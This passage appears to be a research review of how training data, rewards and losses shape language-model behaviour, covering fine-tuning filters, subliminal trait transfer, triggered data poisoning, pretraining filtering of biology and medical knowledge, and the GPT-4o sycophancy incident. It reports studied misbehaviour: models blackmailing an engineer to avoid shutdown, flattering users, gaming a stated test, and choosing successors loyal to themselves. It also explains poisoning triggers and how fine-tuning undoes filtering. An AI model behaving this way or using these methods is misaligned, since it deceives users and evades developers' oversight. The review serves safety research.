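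- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical theories
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each habit, they ranked the examples with several attribution methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the adapter and scored its answers to 100 questions. They compared each result with the result of removing the same number of examples at random.

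Refusal fell clearly more than with random removal, but most of the other habits did not, whichever method chose the examples. The most puzzling habit is telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples (50) contain "valid" near a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the 2,500 highest-ranked examples did not make the model say this less often.

After Rosser and Lee removed the examples that a probe had flagged for ethical theories, the model cited such theories less often, but this was because training had failed. The run had barely turned the mid-trained model into an assistant, so the model showed every other habit less often too.

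Rosser and Lee tried rewriting in one case, and it did no better than removal. They stripped every bold marker from the training examples, and the share of answers with bold type did not fall. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model simply copies the formatting it sees during supervised fine-tuning.

For refusal, they also ran the experiment in reverse. A model trained only on coding problems did not refuse more than before. When they added the quarter of the SFT examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal, the behaviour came back. Removing the same examples had weakened refusal, so this result makes the evidence that they cause it much stronger.

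Large models seem to have the same problem. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that filtering SFT data often works surprisingly poorly and considers seven possible reasons. It examines three traits that Gemini has after SFT alone and other models lack: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test.

### How much has to go

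The weak results might only mean that the rankings were bad. To rule this out, Rosser and Lee used their test mixture, half of which was risky financial advice. For each method, they removed 6,000 of the 12,000 examples, retrained the model and measured emergent misalignment.

| How the removed examples were chosen | Harmful examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 18.72% |
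| At random | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| Gradient-based influence (EK-FAC) | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation differences | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Trained probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 163 | 0% |
| By their known source | 0 | 0% |

The methods can therefore find a cause when a distinct set of examples is responsible. The table also shows that counting the harmful examples left in the data isn't enough to compare the methods. Activation differences left more of them than EK-FAC did, but the resulting model was misaligned half as often.

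Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, measured how much individual harmful examples differ in their effect on a model. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Each figure is an average over 12 training runs.

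Some fine-tuning examples affect the model more than others, but many are redundant. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice produced slightly more misalignment than training on the whole dataset. A filter that catches most of this data may therefore achieve very little if a few hundred examples get through.

Recognising harmful text is also different from predicting its effect. In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and responses, separated the two almost perfectly and did better than EK-FAC. Yet filtering with WildGuard reduced misalignment no more than filtering with EK-FAC. The EK-FAC influence scores worked best on the model that had produced them, so a developer can't count on reusing them for a new model.

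### Taught by examples or already in the model

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model acquired the stubborn habits in mid-training, as part of its assistant character, and that SFT only elicits them. They propose that SFT teaches other habits, such as refusal, through identifiable examples, so removing those examples should remove the habits.

Even if developers remove an example from OLMo 3's SFT data, the model may already have learned the same thing during mid-training. The mid-training data included Tulu 3, an older instruction dataset from which the Allen Institute drew some of the SFT data.

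If the proposal is right, an elicited habit should already be present in the mid-trained model once that model behaves like an assistant, and should also appear after training on unrelated material. A taught habit should appear in neither case, and filtering the fine-tuning examples should reduce it.

| Habit | Difference left once both models give usable answers | Training only on coding problems | Removing flagged examples |
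|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Considerable | No increase | Works |
| Telling users their feelings are valid | Considerable | Weaker increase | Little or no better than random |
| Bold type and other formatting | Considerable | Weaker increase | Little or no better than random |
| The other four habits | Small or none | Increase | Little or no better than random |

Refusal and the last four habits fit well. Another test supports this division. Rosser and Lee took responses from the published OLMo 3 model, cut them off just before a habit appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. The mid-trained model usually produced the habit too, except when the habit was validating feelings or refusing.

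By these tests, SFT taught the model to validate feelings, but filtering did not remove the behaviour, which is a problem for the proposal. Bold type poses a similar problem, because part of the increase in its use remained after the correction for unusable answers, and neither filtering nor rewriting had any effect on it.

To test more directly whether mid-training explained the weak effect of filtering, Rosser and Lee repeated part of the experiment on OLMo 3 before mid-training, when it lacked the assistant character and gave a usable answer only 0.6% of the time. After four times as much training, it showed mostly the same habits. Filtering worked only somewhat better than before, with the clearest gain for validating feelings, which suggests that mid-training is not the whole explanation. Even that improvement is uncertain, because models with weaker habits were often worse assistants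 in general.

Rosser and Lee therefore don't rule out that SFT teaches these habits through faint signals spread over nearly all the data. Training on coding problems can't test this, because the coding solutions came from the same SFT dataset and may carry the same signals. The character explanation seems more likely for the four generic habits, but nobody has a good explanation for the other two yet.

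### Why the two studies cannot be compared directly

Goodfire edited DPO data, using 378,000 preference pairs, and Rosser and Lee edited SFT data, using 25,000 examples. A preference pair isolates a choice between complying and refusing, while an SFT example trains the model on every aspect of a response at once. Rosser and Lee's model gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published version, so their results may not carry over to a full SFT run.

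The most important difference is probably the choice of behaviour. Goodfire selected prompts on which the SFT checkpoint never gave a harmful response and the DPO checkpoint sometimes did, so the behaviour was new. Rosser and Lee chose broad habits, several of which the mid-trained model already had. The results agree where the studies overlap, because Goodfire's behaviour was a loss of refusal, and refusal was the habit that Rosser and Lee could change by filtering.

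Filtering has also worked on ordinary SFT data. Kowal and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. Its score on an instruction-following test rose from 38% to 67%, while harmful outputs increased by about two percentage points. They then trained only on the 5% of conversations that scored lowest along an "evil" direction. The model followed instructions just as well and was less harmful. Here too, the unwanted behaviour had increased during fine-tuning, but the increase was small and preventing it meant discarding 95% of the data.

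### Traits that pass through meaningless data

All these filters depend on an example containing some sign of its effect. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. An extreme case is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which a system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard every response that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. They fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of these lists without the prompt about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats much more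 often than it did before fine-tuning. Because the lists contain only numbers, a reader, judge or keyword filter would find no mention of cats to remove.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises three explanations:

- **Entangled tokens.** Making the word "owl" more likely can also make the number "087" more likely. The model computes the probabilities of its whole vocabulary from one activation, which has far fewer numbers than there are tokens, so it cannot adjust every token independently. The link also runs in reverse, and a prompt containing "087" can make the model favour owls.
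- **Divergence tokens.** At a few positions in the lists, teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Excluding these positions from the student's training mostly stops the transfer.
- **A learned steering vector.** The teacher's system prompt changes its activations in nearly the same way as a steering vector would. In learning to reproduce the numbers, the student acquires a similar vector.

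These three explanations are compatible. The vector could slightly change which numbers the teacher outputs, with the differences appearing at the divergence tokens, and adding the vector could be an easy way for the student to match those outputs. None of the three explains why this would be easier than memorising the numbers.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. Nief and colleagues found that transfer depends heavily on the rank of the LoRA adapter. In one set of experiments, a Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its responses before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, the rate was 1% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and about 10% at rank 512. Training all the weights removed the effect. Leaving out the system prompt used in training reduced the rank-32 student's rate to 12.9%.

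Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that transfer is typically absent when all the weights are trained. They attribute transfer to regularisation, meaning any constraint that keeps the trained model simple or close to its starting point, such as a low-rank adapter. Explicit penalties on change also produced strong transfer, though they might be expected to limit it. *Subliminal Steering* (2026), however, reports that transfer is more reliable and does not require a low-rank adapter when a steering vector, rather than a prompt, gives the teacher its trait.

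The effect therefore shouldn't be dismissed as a quirk of one training method, especially since adapters are so common. It is also easy to miss, because a test without the training prompt may show nothing. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students often acquire traits related to the teacher's, so testing only for the teacher's own trait can miss the effect too. Checking where the data came from may be the most useful precaution, since the effect in the number experiments depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model.

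### Poison that clean data make stronger

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a little bad data was mixed into a large clean dataset and the clean data caused the harm. Developers therefore can't always rely on dilution to make bad data less harmful.

In one experiment, researchers told a Qwen model with 8 billion weights to answer only in German and had it continue number lists for a user called Michael. A student model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and never on prompts with another name or no name. Training longer on the 5,000 lists alone had no such effect, so the extra training steps don't explain the result.

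The effect also occurs without a teacher model. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 600 requests from Michael, answered with bird names that are no longer in use. Afterwards, 8.1% of its responses to prompts mentioning Michael had a 19th-century character. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names, raised this to 71.9%. The researchers found a similar effect in a small image classifier trained on some digits that were marked with a white patch and labelled as sevens. Adding the same kinds of digit without the patch, correctly labelled, made the classifier six times as likely to classify other patched digits as sevens.

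In each case the poisoned examples share a trigger, such as the name Michael, that is missing from the clean ones. Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression that predicts the trait from two inputs, the task and the trigger. When every example contains both, it is impossible to tell from the data which one matters. The regression penalises large coefficients, so it relies on the task, which is a much stronger input than a single name and needs only a small coefficient to fit the data. An ordinary question that mentions Michael does not involve number lists, so the trait stays hidden. When clean examples include the task without the trait, only the name can explain the trait.

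With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the expected share of the trait that appears on ordinary prompts with the trigger is

L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) )

The number q, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The penalty acts like extra examples without the trait, where a examples contain only the task and c examples contain only the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015, and L rises to 76%.

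They chose these constants for the example, so the closeness to 72% is not evidence for the formula. Its qualitative predictions held. Removing the names from all the prompts eliminated the German answers, and so did replacing the clean lists with general instructions, which barely resemble the task. But contrary to the formula, a Gemma model with 4 billion weights learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones.

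A batch of data can pass every test on its own and become harmful in a mixture, so a developer can't show that a suspect batch is safe by training a model on it alone and finding no change. Removing only some of the poisoned data may not help much either. About 500 poisoned lists mixed with 100,000 clean ones were enough for Qwen to learn the trait, so a filter that caught 90% of the original 5,000 poisoned lists could still leave enough.

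Harmful traits can spread this way too, though the measured effect was smaller. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples in which an assistant games the stated test instead of doing the task, under a system prompt that asks for this. Training on these examples alone raised the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt from 4.3% to 6.7%. When they made up 20% of the data and the rest was the model's own normal answers, the rate was 15.7%. With an ordinary system prompt it stayed at 4.5%, so a standard evaluation would have missed this increase.

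These experiments used small models and deliberately constructed poison, and all but one of the language-model experiments used LoRA adapters. The conditions could still arise by accident when a developer combines outputs from specialised models, each with its own template or subject matter. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such identifying features before mixing the data, but have not tested whether this works.

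## Filtering and adding pretraining documents

Rosser and Lee could not remove most habits by filtering their fine-tuning data, possibly because the model had picked them up earlier. Developers can also change the pretraining documents, mainly because the effect is harder to undo. If a model learns something in pretraining and later learns to withhold it, a little more fine-tuning usually brings it back. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that attackers could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to find it and train the model on it. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

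The drawback is that every change needs a new pretraining run. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used about 20,000 GPU hours on each run for a model with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Because each run took so much compute, they could not repeat runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

### From a keyword list to a threshold

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that knew ordinary biology but not the parts that could help someone build a biological weapon. As a safe stand-in they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as dual-use virology, along with 24,453 related documents. Their filter has four steps:

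1. A language model extracts key terms from those documents to make a blocklist.
2. A text search checks every pretraining document. Those with fewer than two listed terms, about 92%, stay in the corpus without further review.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and gives each one a probability of containing the unwanted knowledge.
4. Developers remove the documents that score above a chosen threshold.

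The search is so cheap that the classifier, which reads only the remaining 8%, used less than 1% of the computation that training did.

Raising the classifier's threshold keeps more harmless documents but lets more dangerous ones through. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a corpus of a million are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It removes 950 dangerous documents and 19,980 harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little. For the pretraining data, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, 8.42% of the total. In the mid-training data, the same rule removed 9.36% of documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%.

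Several leading developers say that they filter pretraining data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that explained exactly what it removed or how well the filtering worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and for sexual and similar content, but leaves filters for individual harms to future models. Some developers of biological models have been more specific. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

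### What filtering prevented in Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP-Bio's four-option questions, so a good score didn't necessarily show the target knowledge. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model scores each option without seeing the others, and the option it gives the highest probability counts as its answer. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version. On the multiple-choice version they scored below the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful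 text, lowered the score further.

To test how well filtering holds up under attack, the researchers fine-tuned each model for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the related documents. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by post-training methods. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text made circuit breaking fail, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.

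Filtered models could still use information in their prompts. They answered well when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a paper's abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore look up and use much of what it never learned.

The researchers also tried adding false biology to the mid-training data. This was not clearly better than filtering, and it often raised the models' scores. They concede that 10,000 steps is a modest obstacle, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. Good data may be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover more than biology, cost over $200,000 to make.

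### Filtering single tokens

A document filter discards a whole page because of one paragraph, and it misses short passages in pages that are otherwise harmless. Such passages can teach a model a good deal. GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, and labelled the tokens as follows:

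1. They took an existing SAE for a Gemma model with 9 billion weights, had a language model describe its features, and kept about 600 medical ones.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were far more active than usual (four standard deviations above the mean).
3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which any medical feature was active, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. The aim was to catch the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just its last word.
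4. They trained a small classifier on the labels, because running the SAE over the full corpus would have cost too much. It combines a model that reads forwards with one that reads backwards, since only the surrounding words show whether "virus" refers to medicine or computing.

Developers can then treat the labelled tokens in two ways. **Loss masking** leaves them in the text but drops their terms from the training loss, so the model still uses "catheter" as context but isn't trained to predict it. **Removal** also replaces each labelled token with a placeholder, which keeps the word out of the context but leaves gaps in the training sentences.

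Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. They measured the effect of filtering as a slowdown, or how many times more computation a filtered model needed than an unfiltered one to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. Both figures grew with model size. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and had no measurable loss in performance outside biomedicine, though token filtering made them slightly worse at biology.

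These results depend on good labels. Randomly flipping even a small share of them made filtering much less effective. A lower threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, but the model then gets worse at everything else.

A model can learn to refuse medical questions without knowing medicine. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that the token-filtered model learns to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That is enough for refusing a whole field but not for finer distinctions, and filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease.

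### How little fine-tuning can undo it

The 7,000-fold slowdown compares training runs from scratch, but an attacker starts from a finished model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model with a billion weights had to train on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. It needed 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering.

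These numbers are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Much of the gap probably comes from what was measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether its models could answer questions. A claim that filtering is durable is hard to interpret without knowing how durability was tested.

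Glarou and Jaggi raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens by training against medicine during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the text of the removed medical documents less likely. The advantage over document filtering grew from 3 times for their smallest model to 20 times for the largest. General prediction hardly worsened, but performance on biology questions fell somewhat more than with document filtering alone.

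All these models are far smaller than commercial ones. Larger models learn more from each example, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether they need more extensive filtering and whether dangerous abilities could emerge from data that a filter correctly approves.

### Why dispositions are harder to remove

Filtering works on scientific knowledge but not reliably on toxicity. Maini and colleagues, for example, found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works on knowledge such as how a particular virus mutates because that knowledge depends on a few documents. They suggest that being rude or complying with a harmful request requires no special facts, so a model can piece the behaviour together from almost any text.

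*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) found, as *DETER* did, that training a model against unwanted text did more than leaving that text out of the data. It used influence scores to find the training examples that most encouraged toxic text. Removing the highest-scoring half of the data reduced toxicity by only a third and noticeably damaged the model's fluency. Penalising the model for predicting the worst 2% of tokens lowered one toxicity score from 0.56 to 0.05, while an ordinary toxicity filter lowered it to 0.30.

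The evidence that filtering pretraining documents can remove knowledge is stronger than the evidence that filtering or adding them can change dispositions, because independent groups have found that filtering removes knowledge and have tested this by trying to restore it. For changing dispositions, adding documents looks more promising than removing them, but researchers disagree about how much of the effect survives later training.

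### Adding documents about how AI systems behave

Pretraining data contain a lot of writing about AI, including films and novels in which it turns on people. Tice and colleagues tested whether a model learns from such writing how an AI is supposed to behave. They pretrained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights. They filtered most discussion of AI out of the data for one version. For two others, they added synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

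They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own goals. The models had not yet had any post-training, and each was told that it was an AI assistant. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

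| Pretraining data | Questions covered by the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories and articles about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories and articles about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. Many of the added documents show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered data contained almost nothing about such situations.

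The difference persisted after SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about misaligned AI also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behaviour more easily when the model has already learned to represent it.

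Developers may not need to repeat pretraining for this. When the good examples were added only in the last 1% of base training, the misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. The average score on seven ability tests fell by two to four percentage points.

The main weakness is that the test only has the model choose between two described actions. This shows what the model predicts an AI would do, which may differ from what the model itself would do with real tools and a long task. The added documents also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

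### Documents about a model's intended values

Anthropic has tested a similar method on models that act autonomously. In one scenario, a model working as an email agent learns that it will be shut down and finds material it could use to blackmail the engineer responsible. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspect that when a model's safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned about AI in pretraining. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

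Researchers trained a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have) and on stories about admirable AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. The improvement lasted through RL, but that RL rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment does not show whether the improvement would last if later training encouraged harmful behaviour. Anthropic has applied the techniques in the study to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

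Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misaligned behaviour by training on conversations instead of documents. They fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Across three scenarios, including blackmail, misaligned behaviour fell from 22% to about 1%.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, explain how documents might complement fine-tuning by giving a model reasons for the behaviour in the fine-tuning examples. They fine-tuned two models on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others. One model was first trained on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and it went on to favour cheaper art and transport. The other was first trained on documents that explained them by a liking for American things, and it became more pro-American in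 its political opinions.

In blackmail-style tests, training on documents and then fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither step alone reduced it nearly as much, although fine-tuning alone did equally well on the second model when it used much more data that included written reasoning. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* applied the two-step method to Gemini 3 Flash and found that the chat fine-tuning was effective at instilling traits that carried over to new situations.

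Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when some of the later training data conflict with the added documents. Their models assigned crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. A model with 110 billion weights first trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. It then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both principles gave the same answer. When the principles later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, it followed the charter only 13% of the time.

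The documents were also poor at teaching rules that the fine-tuning examples did not demonstrate. Compliance with two such rules rose from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. In another model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 points after RL without written reasoning. Baines and colleagues also cite a finding by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI that the effects of such documents tend to disappear during training for reasoning.

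These experiments used an artificial task and mostly one run per setting, and laboratories may have better training methods. Still, the experiments suggest that the encouraging results depend on later training that agrees with the documents. The failure would also be easy to overlook, because the model that had switched to the cheapest crews still knew the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before.

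## Correcting the reward or the loss

Cleaning the data doesn't help when the reward reinforces the unwanted behaviour. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions.

### The GPT-4o update

In RL, OpenAI combines many reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like a response. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes this reward and several other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

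Changing the weights on two rewards can make flattery raise the combined reward instead of lowering it, even if neither reward changes. Suppose the primary reward takes one point off a flattering response and the user-feedback reward adds one. With weights of 70% and 30%, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.4 points, but with weights of 40% and 60%, it adds 0.2 points. Each change OpenAI made had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

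The update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal it had just added to the reward, so the trial was poorly suited to catching the problem. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

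OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and decided that personality and behaviour problems could block a release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to refine its training techniques. OpenAI did not say in its longer account whether it had kept the user-feedback reward.

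### Three corrections

Besides returning to an older model, a developer can fix the training itself by removing the faulty reward, subtracting the unwanted concept from the reward, or limiting how much training changes the model.

| Correction | What it needs | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a reward term | A separate term that causes the behaviour | Anything useful that the term taught |
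| Subtract a concept score | A reliable score for the concept | Related behaviours, and accuracy if the penalty is too strong |
| Add a KL penalty on neutral data | The original model and suitable neutral text | Learning that requires large changes |

Removing a reward is the obvious choice when it alone is to blame, as with the goblin mentions. But a model trained without user feedback may repeat mistakes that users would have reported, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Often there is no separate term to remove, because a single label or number covers every property of a response.

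### Subtracting a concept from the reward

In reward shaping, the developer subtracts a concept's score s(y), weighted by λ, from the reward:

r′(y) = r(y) − λs(y)

Putting r′ into the exponential tilt gives a best policy proportional to

p₀(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) × exp( −λs(y)/β )

The last factor cancels the extra probability that the original reward gives to responses with the concept. In RL, developers can compute r′ for each response and train on it. DPO has no explicit reward, so the correction has to go into the loss:

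1. Assume that the preference labels reflect a reward with two parts, r(y) = w(y) + λs(y), where w is what the developer wants to teach.
2. The developer wants a policy tilted by w alone. By the formula behind DPO, such a policy satisfies w(y) = β log( p(y) / p₀(y) ) + β log Z.
3. Substituting this into the first equation gives r(y) = β log( p(y) / p₀(y) ) + λs(y) + β log Z.
4. As in plain DPO, the preference probability is the logistic function σ of the difference between the two rewards, and β log Z cancels. This leaves

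σ( βΔ + λΔs )

Here Δ is log( p/p₀ ) for the chosen response minus the same quantity for the rejected one, and Δs is the difference in their concept scores. The score now has a plus sign because it helps account for the recorded preference, leaving the model's probabilities to account only for the rest.

Training on the loss −log σ(m), where m = βΔ + λΔs, increases Δ with a weight proportional to 1 − σ(m). At the start of training Δ is zero, so plain DPO gives every pair a weight of 1 − σ(0) = 0.50. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher for flattery (Δs = 2), the corrected version with λ = 1 lowers the weight to 1 − σ(2) = 0.12. If the rejected response scores 2 points higher, the weight rises to 0.88, so the model learns mainly from pairs in which flattery cannot explain the choice.

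The correction also changes where training ends. Suppose labellers pick the more flattering response in 88% of such pairs. Plain DPO increases βΔ until σ(βΔ) reaches 0.88, at βΔ = 2. With the correction, the predicted probability is already 0.88 when βΔ is zero, so these pairs no longer make the model more flattering.

Bhalla and colleagues write out this loss for a steering score, which is the increase in a response's log-probability when they add the concept's steering vector to the starting model. Park and colleagues (2024) had earlier used a similar idea to correct the DPO loss for length, because preference training tends to make responses longer.

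The results depend on the behaviour. DPO on the Dolci data had made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and Bhalla and colleagues used reward shaping to counter this in four models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without a matching increase in refusals of harmless ones, and the models kept much of the accuracy they had gained from DPO. Changing λ let the researchers choose how much accuracy to trade for safety.

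Sycophancy was harder to reduce. The SFT model already scored high on sycophancy tests, and DPO changed this only slightly. Raising λ returned sycophancy to roughly the SFT level but no lower, and very large values reduced the model's accuracy. Apart from the physics conversations, the preference data contained few clearly sycophantic responses, so the correction had few examples to act on.

Adding the score instead of subtracting it strengthens a trait. When Bhalla and colleagues rewarded playfulness, the model became steadily more playful as λ rose, while its general performance fell roughly in proportion. The score must also be specific to the trait being changed. Their linear probes for individual kinds of formatting responded to formatting in general, so penalising one kind also reduced others.

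### Limiting the whole update

Reward shaping requires the developer to know which concept to target. The KL penalty in the usual RL objective doesn't, because it discourages change of every kind. Supervised fine-tuning normally has no such penalty, but developers can add one:

loss = task loss + λ × KL divergence from the original model

The choice of text for computing the divergence matters. On neutral data, such as everyday requests unrelated to the task, the penalty discourages changes to those answers and leaves the model freer to change on the task. Suppose the original model gives two possible next words probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the trained model gives them 60% and 40%. The divergence at that position is

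0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23

and training adds λ times this amount to the loss. The neutral data need to resemble the situations into which a bad habit might spread, since the penalty does not directly protect behaviour elsewhere. Nor does it remove habits that the original model already has. If the SFT model is sycophantic, the penalty helps to keep it so.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a stricter version that computes the penalty on the training examples themselves. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, then counted its misaligned answers to unrelated questions and to new questions from the same field as the training data.

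| Training data | Unrelated questions, no penalty | Unrelated questions, KL penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the broad misalignment and added almost no training time. It also prevented the model from learning much of the narrow behaviour it was trained on. That behaviour was harmful in this case, but the penalty could also block behaviour that a company wants when it fine-tunes a model for a specialised purpose.

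To test this on harmless material, Kaczér and colleagues invented algebra problems in which the arithmetic signs had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to between 30% and 38% on the three versions with changed signs, but with the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%. The penalty did no harm when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, where its score rose from 0% to 45% with the penalty and 42% without. In RL on school mathematics, a smaller model reached 88% with the penalty and 91% without.

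It is therefore hard to predict which tasks a KL penalty will block. The algebra and Faroese results may differ because the algebra problems directly contradicted what the model had learned, while Faroese mostly added to it. Kaczér and colleagues do not establish how often the problem would arise in real use.

### Using internal features as the reward

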